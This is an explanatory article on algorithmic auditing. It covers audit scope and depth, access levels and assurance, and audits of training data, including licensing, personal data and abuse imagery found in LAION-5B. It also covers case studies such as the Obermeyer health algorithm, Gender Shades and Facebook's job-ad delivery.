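# How deep an algorithmic audit should go: from checking datasets to reviewing institutions

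## What an algorithmic audit is, and what it can cover

An algorithmic audit is a systematic check of an automated system, or of the people who build or run it, against a stated claim, rule or standard. The system may score job applicants, estimate a defendant's chance of reoffending, choose the next video in a feed or answer questions as a chatbot. Regulators, consulting firms, academics, journalists, campaign groups and the companies that own the systems all carry out audits. Audits are needed because a developer knows far more about its system than the business that buys it, and the business knows more than the applicant it turns away. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four British regulators, describes audit as one way to narrow this gap by having a specialist review the system and tell the others what they need to know.

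Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, observed that almost any empirical study of an algorithm is now called an audit. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, use a stricter definition that requires criteria fixed beforehand. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, also require a specific, named target, an auditor who is independent of the engineering team, and a purpose of accountability, meaning that the result should inform a judgement with consequences. The definition that Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes from a recent MIT Press book is likewise based on claims, expectations or standards. All these stricter definitions require something to judge the system against, so measuring a system without such a standard provides information about it but is not an audit.

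An audit goes through roughly four stages, which Birhane and colleagues set out. Suppose a firm sells a tool that reads CVs and scores applicants, and a supermarket chain uses the scores to decide whom to interview. The auditor first decides which harm to look for, such as the tool passing over women. The auditor then chooses a standard, which could be a vague principle of fairness or an exact test like the American four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Third, the auditor measures the tool against that standard, and finally reports the results to someone who can act on them, whether that is the firm, a regulator or the public.

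### Benchmarks, impact assessments and red-teaming

Several neighbouring activities use the same tools as an audit, and it is easy to confuse them with one.

A benchmark test is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for calculating a score. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures or describes a property, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true. Running a benchmark is evaluation, and it becomes part of an audit when somebody compares the score with a claim, such as the vendor's promise that the tool reads 95% of CVs correctly. For much the same reason, Birhane and colleagues excluded from their survey of audits papers that studied fairness or performance in the abstract and papers about models that the researchers had trained themselves as illustrations.

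An impact assessment is mostly a forecast of how a system might affect society, made before the system goes into use by the people who build or commission it. *Examining the Black Box* (2020), the Ada Lovelace Institute's guide to these terms for policymakers, traces the risk-assessment version to environmental impact assessments. Impact assessments and audits overlap. The Institute also describes impact evaluations that researchers do after a system is in use, and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum counts impact assessments among the methods of audit. A workable way to distinguish the two is to treat an impact assessment as something an auditor can check, looking at whether the firm did one, whether it acted on it, and whether the forecast proved accurate.

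In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and succeed when they find an input that makes the system misbehave. If they find none, the result is hard to interpret without knowing how long they looked and what they tried. An auditor may use a red team, and Brundage and colleagues include red-teaming among their audit methods, but the auditor still has to say which claim the attack was meant to test.

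### Two ancestors

Algorithmic auditing descends from two practices that have little in common except the name.

One is the audit study, a field experiment on discrimination. Accounts of when it began differ by about thirty years. Vecchione and colleagues trace it to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups worked with researchers to document race relations. Civil rights had no statutory protection yet, so these groups relied mainly on information to persuade people. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large in-person tests of the housing market. Researchers sent out pairs of testers matched on traits such as age and appearance, so that the two differed, as far as possible, only in race.

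Later researchers moved to correspondence studies, which replace the testers with paper. They write résumés of equal quality, put a name that signals one race or another at the top by a random draw, and count the replies. Because chance alone decides which employer gets which name, a consistent difference in replies must come from the name. (What the name signals is a harder matter. It may suggest social class as well as race.)

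Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed adapting housing discrimination tests to internet platforms. They outlined five designs: reading the platform's code, surveying its users, sending it automated queries, creating fake accounts run by software ("sock puppets"), and recruiting real people as testers. These studies would also have a different purpose. The housing tests estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, without focusing on any one of them, whereas a study of a search engine is nearly always about one company, often a dominant one with strong reasons to resist. Sandvig and colleagues thought the work would resemble investigative reporting or a prosecution more than a survey.

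Algorithmic audits have a precedent in SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines launched in 1960 and that travel agents across the United States came to use. Rival airlines noticed that its search results favoured American's flights and compiled records of the pattern. Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, presents this as one of the earliest known audits of this kind. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered booking systems to disclose their criteria for ranking flights to anyone who asked.

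Algorithmic auditing also grew out of financial auditing. The key difference, Metaxa says in the same interview, is that a company under financial audit has to hand over its records, while most AI auditors work from the outside, without the company's consent. Accounting also supplied many of the rules and institutions that the field now borrows, such as rules on auditor independence and public bodies that inspect auditors.

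The Ada Lovelace Institute calls one tradition a "bias audit", a narrow test of one hypothesis, and the other a "regulatory inspection", a broad examination of whether a system complies with rules. Much confusion arises when people hear "audit" and assume a regulatory inspection took place, when it was only a bias audit.

### Five levels of scope

Scope is what an audit covers. There are five places where an auditor can look, and the invented hiring tool shows how they differ.

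The training data is the set of examples the model learned from, here perhaps ten years of job applications and a record of who was hired. The auditor looks at who appears in the data, how the firm collected it and who labelled it, all of which *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) lists as items for audit. The aim is to establish what the model had the chance to learn, and about whom. If past managers rarely hired women for night shifts, the data records that as the right answer. Firms often keep their data private, so auditors sometimes study a public dataset instead and try to generalise from it.

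To audit outputs, the auditor submits CVs and compares the scores, or collects scores that the tool has already given to real applicants. The auditor then checks whether the system behaves as its maker claims or as the law requires. This level is closest to the old audit study. An auditor who examines only outputs can establish that women score lower, but will usually struggle to say why.

The model's internals are the numbers it learned in training (its weights), the values it computes as it processes a CV (its activations) and the code around them. An auditor examines these internals to learn how the model arrives at a score and whether it could behave in ways that no test input triggered. For example, the tool might be using postcode as a proxy for ethnicity.

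An audit of process and use covers how the team built and tested the tool and how people use its scores. Recruiters may read only the top twenty names, or the supermarket may have set a cut-off that the vendor's manual advises against. The auditor examines how the software, staff and rules together affect applicants. Vecchione and colleagues argue for such "end-to-end" audits and want auditors to study the conditions in which people actually use a system, rather than those its maker recommends. An audit of a system together with its users, rules and setting is also called a sociotechnical audit.

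At the organisational level, the auditor examines who can block a release, what happens to complaints, what managers earn bonuses for, and which other models the firm runs. The aim is to judge whether the firm can find and fix its own problems, including those in systems the auditor never tested. This involves more than reviewing policies and committees. For companies that build the most capable AI models, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider the models and systems, the computing hardware, and governance together.

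Other writers classify audits differently. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum distinguishes three types: governance, empirical (inputs and outputs) and technical (data, code and method). Birhane and colleagues sorted 341 academic papers using one category for data, one for products, models and algorithms together, and one for the "ecosystem", which includes the communities that a system affects. The choice of categories matters little, and a single audit can span several levels.

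### Scope is different from depth

Depth is how closely the auditor examines whatever the audit covers. It depends on access, time and methods, and on how much the auditor checks instead of taking the audited firm's word for it.

Suppose two auditors visit the hiring-tool firm. One has three weeks to audit the whole company. She reads the policies, studies the organisation chart, talks to four managers and accepts a signed statement that the team tests every release for bias. The other has five months to audit a single model. He obtains the weights, reruns the firm's own tests, writes new ones, and confirms that his copy is the same model that scores the supermarket's applicants.

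Her audit is broader than his but less deep, and either could miss something serious. If the bias tests stopped in March, she would not know, because she never opened the logs. He would probably catch a flaw in the model, but he might not learn that the firm sells an older, worse model to a different client. A reader who took his good report on one model as a good report on the firm would be making what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion about the whole from a check of one part.

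An audit's scope and its depth are separate, though easily confused. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum confuses them when it describes a review of governance documents as one level of audit and calls output tests and technical inspection "deeper". That ordering fits a reviewer who only reads the documents. But a governance review can go deep if the auditor interviews staff in several departments and compares the written policy with records of what people decided. An auditor who runs the vendor's own test set once and copies down the result has done a technical test, but a very shallow one.

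An auditor with a fixed budget has to choose between breadth and depth, since covering more of the company means examining each part less closely. The right balance also depends on the stakes. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum thinks a deep technical audit may suit medical screening, where people's health is at risk, but that most other settings do not need one.

### Who does the audit

An organisation's own staff carry out an internal audit, and outsiders carry out an external one. The outsiders may be hired by the organisation, appointed under a law or acting on their own initiative.

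Papers on algorithmic audits use "internal" and "external" inconsistently, which can mislead readers who compare them. Cen and Alur call outsiders "external" if the company hired them and "third-party" if it did not, as with regulators and journalists. Birhane and colleagues call anyone with a contract "internal". The independent auditors whom large platforms must hire under the European Union's Digital Services Act are therefore external in one paper and internal in the other. One reason to classify contracted auditors as internal is that the audited company usually chooses and pays them.

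*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) describes an internal audit that takes place during product development, before launch, when changes are still easy to make. Internal audits can lack credibility, however. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders tend not to regard them as independent, and that companies rarely share the results. It also matters how separate the auditors are from the people who built the system. If the product team checks its own work, Diakopoulos would rather call it an evaluation than an audit.

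External auditors who act on their own initiative can choose their questions freely and publish what they find, but they often cannot get the information they need, and the company they audit may retaliate.

### Three kinds of access

An auditor can have three broad kinds of access to a model, as defined in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, the auditor can only choose inputs and see outputs, for example by submitting CVs and seeing the scores they receive. Grey-box access adds some internal signals or settings, such as the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next word. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the whole model, including its weights and activations, calculate how a small change in an input would shift the result, and train the model further to see how it changes.

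None of these kinds of access includes information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as documentation, training data and internal test results. Casper and colleagues call access to this information "outside-the-box" access. Auditors who review processes or organisations depend on it, because they could have all of the hiring model's weights and still not know how recruiters use it.

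Researchers draw the boundaries between types of access differently. Casper and colleagues class training data as outside-the-box access, while Brundage and colleagues include it in white-box access. It is therefore safer to ask what exactly an auditor saw than to rely on these labels. Access is also useful only if there is something to examine. Verma and colleagues use "auditability" for the qualities that make a system checkable at all, such as logs, documentation and data that someone can trace to its source. If the hiring firm never recorded which version of the model scored which applicant, an auditor cannot reconstruct that information, even with the firm's full cooperation.

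### What assurance means

Assurance is the confidence that an audit gives to the people who rely on it. It depends on what the auditor covered, how deeply, with what access and with how much independence. It reflects how sure the auditor is of the findings, whether they are good or bad. As Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor could in principle report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

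Accountants grade assurance as "limited" or, one step up, "reasonable". Brundage and colleagues propose four grades, called AI Assurance Levels, for developers of the most capable AI systems. The higher grades differ from the lower ones largely in how well an audit can detect dishonesty. An auditor who works mainly from material the company supplies can catch honest mistakes, but needs much more access and time to catch a company that is trying to deceive.

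Readers can judge the assurance an audit gives only if the auditor explains how the work was done. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) lists what a report can include for this purpose: what was in and out of scope, a statement on the auditor's independence, the level of assurance and a summary of the work. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum holds that an audit without commonly agreed standards can offer advice but no assurance, presumably because outsiders can't tell what a pass means.

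Audit results can also go out of date. Some firms retrain their models every week or even every day, and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum warns that earlier results may no longer hold after retraining. The public also tends to believe that an audit guarantees more, such as the absence of fraud, than auditors actually undertake to check. Brundage and colleagues call this the "expectations gap". An applicant who sees "independently audited" on the supermarket's careers page cannot tell whether the auditor spent five months examining the model or an afternoon reading company policies.

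## Inspecting the training data

Auditors of a dataset mostly want to know who appears in it, whether its labels are correct, where its contents came from, and whether any of it is illegal or private. The invented hiring tool might have been trained on a few thousand applications, and an auditor could read many of them. Image generators and chatbots learn from billions of items that software collected from the web, far more than the people who compiled them could review.

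### Counting who is represented

An auditor of the hiring tool would start by tallying past applicants by sex, age and ethnicity. She would then repeat the tally for the people the firm hired, because a dataset that is half women may still contain very few women marked as good hires. She would also need a benchmark for both tallies, such as the working population near the supermarket's stores.

Text from the web has no column for the writer's sex or ethnicity, so auditors count something they can detect. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, counted languages. They audited 44 popular collections, containing 1,858 datasets, that developers use for fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which a language model learns to follow instructions. They gave each country k a score for how well the datasets cover the languages its people speak:

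$$S_k = \sum_{l} \left( p_{kl} \times \sum_{i} w_{li} \right)$$

Here p is the share of people in country k who speak language l, and w is 1 if dataset i contains that language and 0 otherwise. If 60% of a country speaks a language found in 500 datasets and the other 40% speaks one found in 10, the country scores 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 10 = 304.

English-speaking and Western European countries scored highest, while much of Asia, Africa and South America had little or no coverage. The score probably overstates how well the poorly covered countries are represented, because a dataset with a dozen sentences in Swahili counts as much as one with a million. Mahari and colleagues note that even text in the languages of poorer countries nearly always came from North American or European creators and websites.

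### Checking labels and tracing origins

To check a label, an auditor needs a second source for the same fact. For the hiring tool, she could compare the "hired" column with the payroll.

Mahari and colleagues did this with licences, the terms on which a dataset's creators let others use it. Their annotators collected every licence statement they could find for a dataset on hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face and in the paper that introduced it. They then looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself rather than the accompanying code, and sorted the licences by what they allow. If a dataset had several, they used the strictest.

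The hosting sites listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. The annotators reduced that share to about 30%. The sites also listed overly permissive terms for 16% to 29% of datasets, depending on the site, mostly because contributors had mistaken the code's licence for the data's. A company that relied on those labels could easily have trained a commercial product on data meant only for research.

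Developers often combine old datasets into new ones and cite only the latest package, so volunteers went through about 500 academic papers to find where the text first came from. Wikipedia was the most common source, at about 15% of datasets, and another 7% came from web pages that the creators did not identify. The team published its records with a tool that lets developers filter datasets by licence. However, the team checked only what the creators had declared. Many creators had downloaded other people's writing, and the team did not settle whether they had the legal right to license it.

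### Sampling when nobody can read everything

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, looked for personal information in DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion image links with captions. They used a random sample of 0.1%, or 12.8 million items. Every item had the same chance of selection, so the share of the sample that contains, say, a passport is a fair estimate of the share in the whole collection.

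Even the sample was too large to read, so software screened it first. One program extracted text from the images. Another searched this text and the captions for personal details such as names, addresses and card numbers. It made many mistakes, such as taking random strings of digits for bank account numbers, so the researchers inspected flagged items by hand and counted only those they could confirm.

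Their search for résumés shows how many results a manual check can remove. A keyword search found 3,634 images that the researchers could download, of which 805 were legible résumés that did not look fake. The researchers then tried to find each person online, and accepted a match only if a LinkedIn profile or news story shared at least three details with the résumé, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year. That left 168 résumés. Multiplying by a thousand gives an estimate of 168,000 for the whole collection, with a range of 136,000 to 200,000 to allow for chance in the sample. The range does not allow for résumés that the search missed, including those of people with no public profile, so the true number is probably higher.

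Hong and colleagues also found credit cards, passports, driving licences and children's birth certificates in CommonPool. The dataset's download program blurs faces by default, but they estimate that it misses at least 100 million. The compilers had reason to expect this, because their own test had shown that the face detector found only about 91% of faces.

An audit of web data also goes out of date quickly. When the researchers downloaded their sample in April 2025, two years after CommonPool's release, 21.4% of the links no longer worked, so two companies that download the collection a year apart will train on somewhat different data.

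### Searching for rare and illegal images

Random sampling is a poor way to find very rare items. If an auditor finds no example of something in a random sample of 12.8 million items from a dataset of 12.8 billion, she can conclude with 95% confidence only that the dataset contains fewer than about 3,000 examples. That bound is far too weak for images of child sexual abuse.

Thiel (2023) therefore used a targeted search in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He examined LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion image links, parts of which were used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled it, had already scored each link for how likely it was to be unsafe for general viewing. Thiel's team at Stanford started with the links marked unsafe, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.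 The team went through more than 32 million entries in all, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023).

The team could not legally look at the images, so it used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that reduces an image to a short digital fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity legally allowed to handle such material, confirmed matches where it could. The team then searched for images that closely resembled the confirmed ones, because abuse images tend to have others like them nearby. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that in one segment of the dataset, 27 matches led to 2,773 similar images. About 1,954 of these were still online, and they produced 88 more matches. Across the dataset, the search found 3,226 suspected images,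 and outside bodies validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*.

A random 0.1% sample of LAION-5B would have contained, on average, one of those 1,008 images, and more than a third of such samples would have contained none.

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version the following August. LAION (2024) reports that it compared the links with a list from Thiel and 16.2 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations, and removed 2,236 matches. It calls this an upper bound on links to material those organisations knew about, since many of the links were probably dead. That bound may be too low, because LAION matched exact fingerprints, which change completely if somebody resizes or re-saves a picture. PhotoDNA can recognise an altered copy. Neither method can recognise an image that no child-protection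 organisation has seen, so Thiel also searched for similar images and ran software classifiers.

LAION also complained that it had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist one day before publication, and that earlier notice would have let it remove the links sooner. Withdrawing the dataset did not affect copies that people had already downloaded, which LAION could only urge them to delete or clean. The Stanford report had recommended retiring image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible. One developer, Runway, took Stable Diffusion 1.5 off Hugging Face in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

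A smaller dataset had a far higher proportion of harmful images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes a check of NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 pictures that researchers use to build nudity detectors. The charity found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to show abuse or other harmful material involving minors, about one in a thousand. The site that hosted the dataset no longer offers those images, but more than 250 academic works had already cited or used NudeNet or a detector trained on it.

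A search like this also needs a threshold for how closely two fingerprints must match, and the result depends heavily on it. In 2025 Amazon scanned the web data it had gathered for AI training for child sexual abuse material and reported every possible match to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that Amazon deliberately set a loose threshold. Amazon did not state in its reports where the images came from, and the center said it could not act on the reports.

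Amazon (2026) gave the final count in a letter to the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Its software had flagged 1,098,047 items, and human reviewers confirmed 4,376 as abuse material. Amazon retracted the other 99.6%. A loose threshold makes sense for cleaning data, since losing a million harmless pictures does a developer little harm. But the raw count overstated the amount of abuse material in the data by a factor of about 250.

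### Datasheets

In a datasheet, a dataset's compilers describe why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and what it is suitable for. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the best-known format. Hugging Face, where developers share datasets and models, has its own template, called a dataset card.

Many datasets have no such document. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023 and found that only 30.9% had a card with anything written on it. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) similarly found no card for 71.5% of 6,758 datasets, and only 18% of the existing cards documented the source of the data. Documentation is no better on other sites. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined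 100 datasets from four repositories and found that very few had more than half of the information it checked for.

These averages make the situation look worse than it is for most users, because datasets with cards accounted for 95% of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had some content in every section, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Even in the top 100, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up just 2.1% of the text. Yang and colleagues also counted a section as complete if it had the right title and some content, so a section could qualify even if its content was false.

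An auditor can treat a datasheet as a list of claims to test, and can sometimes find a problem just by comparing it with the licence. CommonPool's compilers were fairly candid in their datasheet, writing that it was "highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset", but it took Hong and colleagues' audit to estimate how much. The compilers also said they intended the dataset for academic research, yet released the list of links under a licence that permits commercial use.

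### Correct records and the wrong target

A dataset could pass all these checks and still produce a harmful model. The best-known example is a program that American health systems and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied it at a large academic hospital.

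The algorithm scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the extra-care programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients and linked them to medical records, including diagnoses and laboratory tests. They compared Black and White patients with the same score. If the score measured need equally well for both, the two groups should have been equally sick. At the 97th percentile, however, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

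The disparity arose because the hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but the developers had trained the program to predict cost. Sick people tend to cost more, but because Black patients have worse access to care, the American health system spends less on them than on equally sick White patients. A program that predicts cost accurately will therefore rank Black patients too low. Remedying the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

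An auditor who examined only the training data would have missed the underspending on Black patients. She would have found thousands of Black patients in the data, and claims that matched what insurers had paid. Testing the predictions against actual costs would not have helped either, because the program predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. The study's table of averages, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, might have reassured her, because Black patients cost $8,442 a year and White patients $7,540. The underspending appears only when costs are compared with illness, since Black patients had 58% more active conditions but the system spent only 12% more on them.

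This is arguably still a fault in the data, and a good data auditor should question the choice of label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents one method for doing this, AEquity, which compares several possible labels and identifies the one that distorts the results least for a given group. It needed only 1,024 patients, about 3% of the health-care data, to compare total cost, avoidable cost and number of chronic conditions as labels.

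But a method like this works only if somebody has recorded an alternative target and the auditor knows what the score is for, which she has to learn from the people who use the program. No dataset can settle whether a hospital should ration nurses by score at all, because that is a question about the hospital's aims. The invented hiring tool has a similar weakness, because it learned whom past managers hired, while the supermarket wants to know who would do the job well.

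### What the data can predict about the model

Flaws in a dataset are a good reason to test the models trained on it, but it is hard to predict reliably from the flaws alone how those models will behave.

CommonPool's compilers trained image models on pictures with blurred faces and found that the models could still classify people by race and gender far better than chance. They suspected that the models were using other parts of the picture, or faces that the blurring had missed. A model may therefore still be able to infer a sensitive detail after it has been removed from the data.

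It is similarly hard to predict whether a model will leak private information. Hong and colleagues point out that a model will not necessarily leak the personal data it was trained on, although other researchers have extracted over a thousand training images from image generators. Hong and colleagues also cite evidence that removing some personal information can lead a model to memorise what is left.

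The Stanford report also makes cautious claims about abuse images. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, it says their presence need not drastically change what a model produces, because a model can combine the concepts of children and sexual activity by itself. It says some influence is still likely, and identifies repeated copies as a particular concern because they reinforce the images of specific victims. Cleaning a dataset protects those victims from further circulation of the pictures, but does not make the model safe.

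Gaps in coverage are probably a better guide, because a model has little chance to learn a language that barely appears in its training data. Mahari and colleagues expect models trained on the datasets they studied to work worse for people outside the West, but finding out how much worse would require testing the models.

There is also a practical argument for auditing data even if the predictions are rough. Many developers train on the same few collections, and people have downloaded the DataComp datasets, which include CommonPool, more than two million times. Hong and colleagues argue that fixing the source may be more effective than dealing with each model's harms separately.

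### When the developer withholds the data

Outside auditors have to find substitutes for a company's private data unless a law on data quality requires the company to disclose it.

A public dataset can be a close substitute for a company's own training data. CommonPool overlaps heavily with LAION-5B, and the developers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen have disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B. But a company may have filtered its own copy, and outsiders cannot tell how well. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic told Bloomberg that they search their training data for child abuse images, as The Star reports, but the public cannot verify how thoroughly they do it.

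An auditor can also test whether a model was trained on a particular document. Language models tend to assign higher probabilities to text from their training data than to similar text they were not trained on. The auditor uses these probabilities to score the suspected document and, say, 999 comparable documents that she knows the developer did not use. If the suspected document scores higher than all of them, the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

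*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) extends this approach from single documents to whole collections. It can also pick out suspicious items within a collection while controlling the rate of false accusations. The case studies include copyrighted books, scientific papers, and medical questions and answers. Finding comparable documents is difficult. If the suspected books are all older than the comparison books, a difference in scores may reflect their age. The framework estimates how much extra error such mismatches cause, but an auditor still has to find a reasonable comparison.

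With white-box access she can use a stronger signal. *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (2026) describes GradAudit, which uses gradients, a measure of how further training on an item would change the model's weights. The researchers tested it on medical data with models of 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and it worked better on the larger ones, which memorise more. They expect this to continue as models grow, and they may be right, but 7 billion parameters is small by commercial standards.

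Both methods require the auditor to start with a specific item suspected of being in the training data. An author could use them to check whether a company used her book. They are of little use for finding out who is missing from the data or whether the labels are correct, and they could not have revealed that the health-care program predicted cost.

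## Testing deployed systems from outside

An auditor with only black-box access can still use a system as a customer would and record what it does. The main test designs differ in what the auditor holds constant, which determines how many explanations remain when two results differ.

### Changing one trait at a time

A paired-input audit adapts the correspondence study to software. The auditor might send the invented hiring tool each of 1,000 CVs twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and change nothing else.

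Suppose the tool recommends both versions of 160 CVs and neither version of 780. In the remaining 60 pairs, it recommends only the man's version 40 times and only the woman's 20 times. If the name made no difference, those 60 pairs would split about evenly, and chance would produce a split at least this uneven less than 2% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence that the name matters. But the tool recommended 200 men and 180 women, so the impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often) is 0.9, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. The same result would fail a standard that prohibits any effect of the name.

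Auditing a chatbot takes an extra step because the chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. The auditor has to submit identical CVs repeatedly to learn how much the scores vary on their own before she can tell whether swapping the name affects them.

A paired test can also miss discrimination that doesn't depend on names. If the tool marks down career breaks, and more women than men have taken one, it will reject more women. It would still pass the test, because it would score both versions of each CV the same.

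### Simulated users and real users

A social media feed depends on what the user did earlier, so an auditor cannot test it with one input. She can simulate users with sock-puppet accounts, each with a fixed age, location and routine. Two accounts might watch the same videos for the same number of seconds and differ only in their stated age. She would also run two identical accounts to see how much their feeds differ anyway.

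An auditor controls everything a simulated user does, so she can check a platform's statements about that user. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of TikTok's explanations for its recommendations. TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to some accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on those explanations to learn how the recommender works would have been misled.

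The weakness of simulated accounts is that someone has to invent the user. Solarova and colleagues cite evidence that small choices, such as the account's settings or the length of each session, can change an audit's conclusion. An auditor can guard against this by repeating the test with different settings, but the simulated users may still behave unlike any real person.

Real users can instead donate data by giving the auditor a copy of what the platform showed them. Diakopoulos considers this better evidence than simulation because it records people's own experience of the feed. But the auditor can hold almost nothing constant across donors. If female donors saw fewer adverts for engineering jobs, the platform may have treated them differently because of their sex, or they may have searched for different things. People who volunteer their data may also differ from those who don't. Donated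 data is therefore better than simulated accounts for estimating how often people come across something, but worse for isolating the reason.

With either method, an auditor who looks only at what the platform showed may miss some effects. Solarova and colleagues point to large user studies in which harm emerged from how people were exposed to content and responded to it over time.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

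An auditor can use a benchmark whose answers she already knows to give several systems the same test and repeat the comparison later. The best-known audit of this kind is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies people in photographs as male or female.

Existing collections of test faces were unsuitable because most of the people in them had lighter skin (79.6% in one and 86.2% in another). Tests on such collections can miss a serious fault. If darker-skinned women make up 5% of the faces, an error rate of 35% among them adds less than two percentage points to the overall rate.

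Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set of photographs from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale, and the researchers labelled sex based on names, titles and appearance. They then compared the errors for darker women, darker men, lighter women and lighter men. IBM's software misclassified the sex of 34.7% of the darker women (roughly 94 of 271) and about one of the 385 lighter men. The portraits were easy to classify because the light was steady and people faced the camera, so errors were probably more common on everyday photographs.

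The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017, about seven weeks before the press reported the findings and named the companies. All three companies released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) then repeated the test on the same faces.

| Error rate (%) | Darker women, May 2017 | Darker women, August 2018 | Lighter men, May 2017 | Lighter men, August 2018 | All faces, May 2017 | All faces, August 2018 |
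|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 1.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 12.1 | 4.4 |

The companies improved most for the group that the audit had drawn attention to. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered, and found error rates for darker women of 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos. Those figures resemble the named companies' results from before publication, which suggests that publicity caused at least part of the improvement. The comparison would be stronger with 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos, which would show how much those two improved over the same period without being named.

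It is also unclear how far the improvement extends beyond the published measure. The researchers had not shared their set of faces with any company, so the companies could not have trained on it directly, although the paper named the six parliaments the faces came from. The error rate leaves out faces that the software failed to detect, so products were not penalized for missing difficult faces. The test also covered only how well the software guessed a person's sex. Police forces use facial recognition mainly to identify suspects, which an auditor would have to test separately.

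Few audits have had this much effect. Birhane and colleagues concluded from their survey that AI audits do not often lead to a product change, a recall or a new rule. Raji and Buolamwini attribute the response partly to naming several competitors at once, which gave each company reason to worry that the others would fix the problem first.

### Who saw Facebook's job adverts

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, such as adults in the Netherlands, and Facebook's software then selects who in that audience will see the advert. To test how the software selects people, an auditor can place an advert with the widest possible audience and look at who gets it.

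Global Witness, a British campaign group, tested Facebook in the United Kingdom in 2021 by placing adverts for real jobs. Men made up 96% of the people who saw an advert for mechanics and 75% of those who saw one for pilots. Women made up 95% of the audience for an advert for nursery nurses and 77% for one for psychologists. The group also submitted adverts targeted to exclude women or people over 55. Facebook approved them, and Global Witness withdrew them before anyone saw them.

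Global Witness extended the test to six countries for *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023). It asked only that the adverts go to adults who lived in a given country or had recently been there. Facebook required advertisers to choose a goal for each campaign, and the group chose clicks, so the software targeted the people most likely to click. The adverts were real vacancies from the job site Indeed, with neutral pictures and wording, a lawyer for Bureau Clara Wichmann told Anadolu Agency in 2026. Bureau Clara Wichmann is a Dutch women's rights organisation that later used the results in a complaint.

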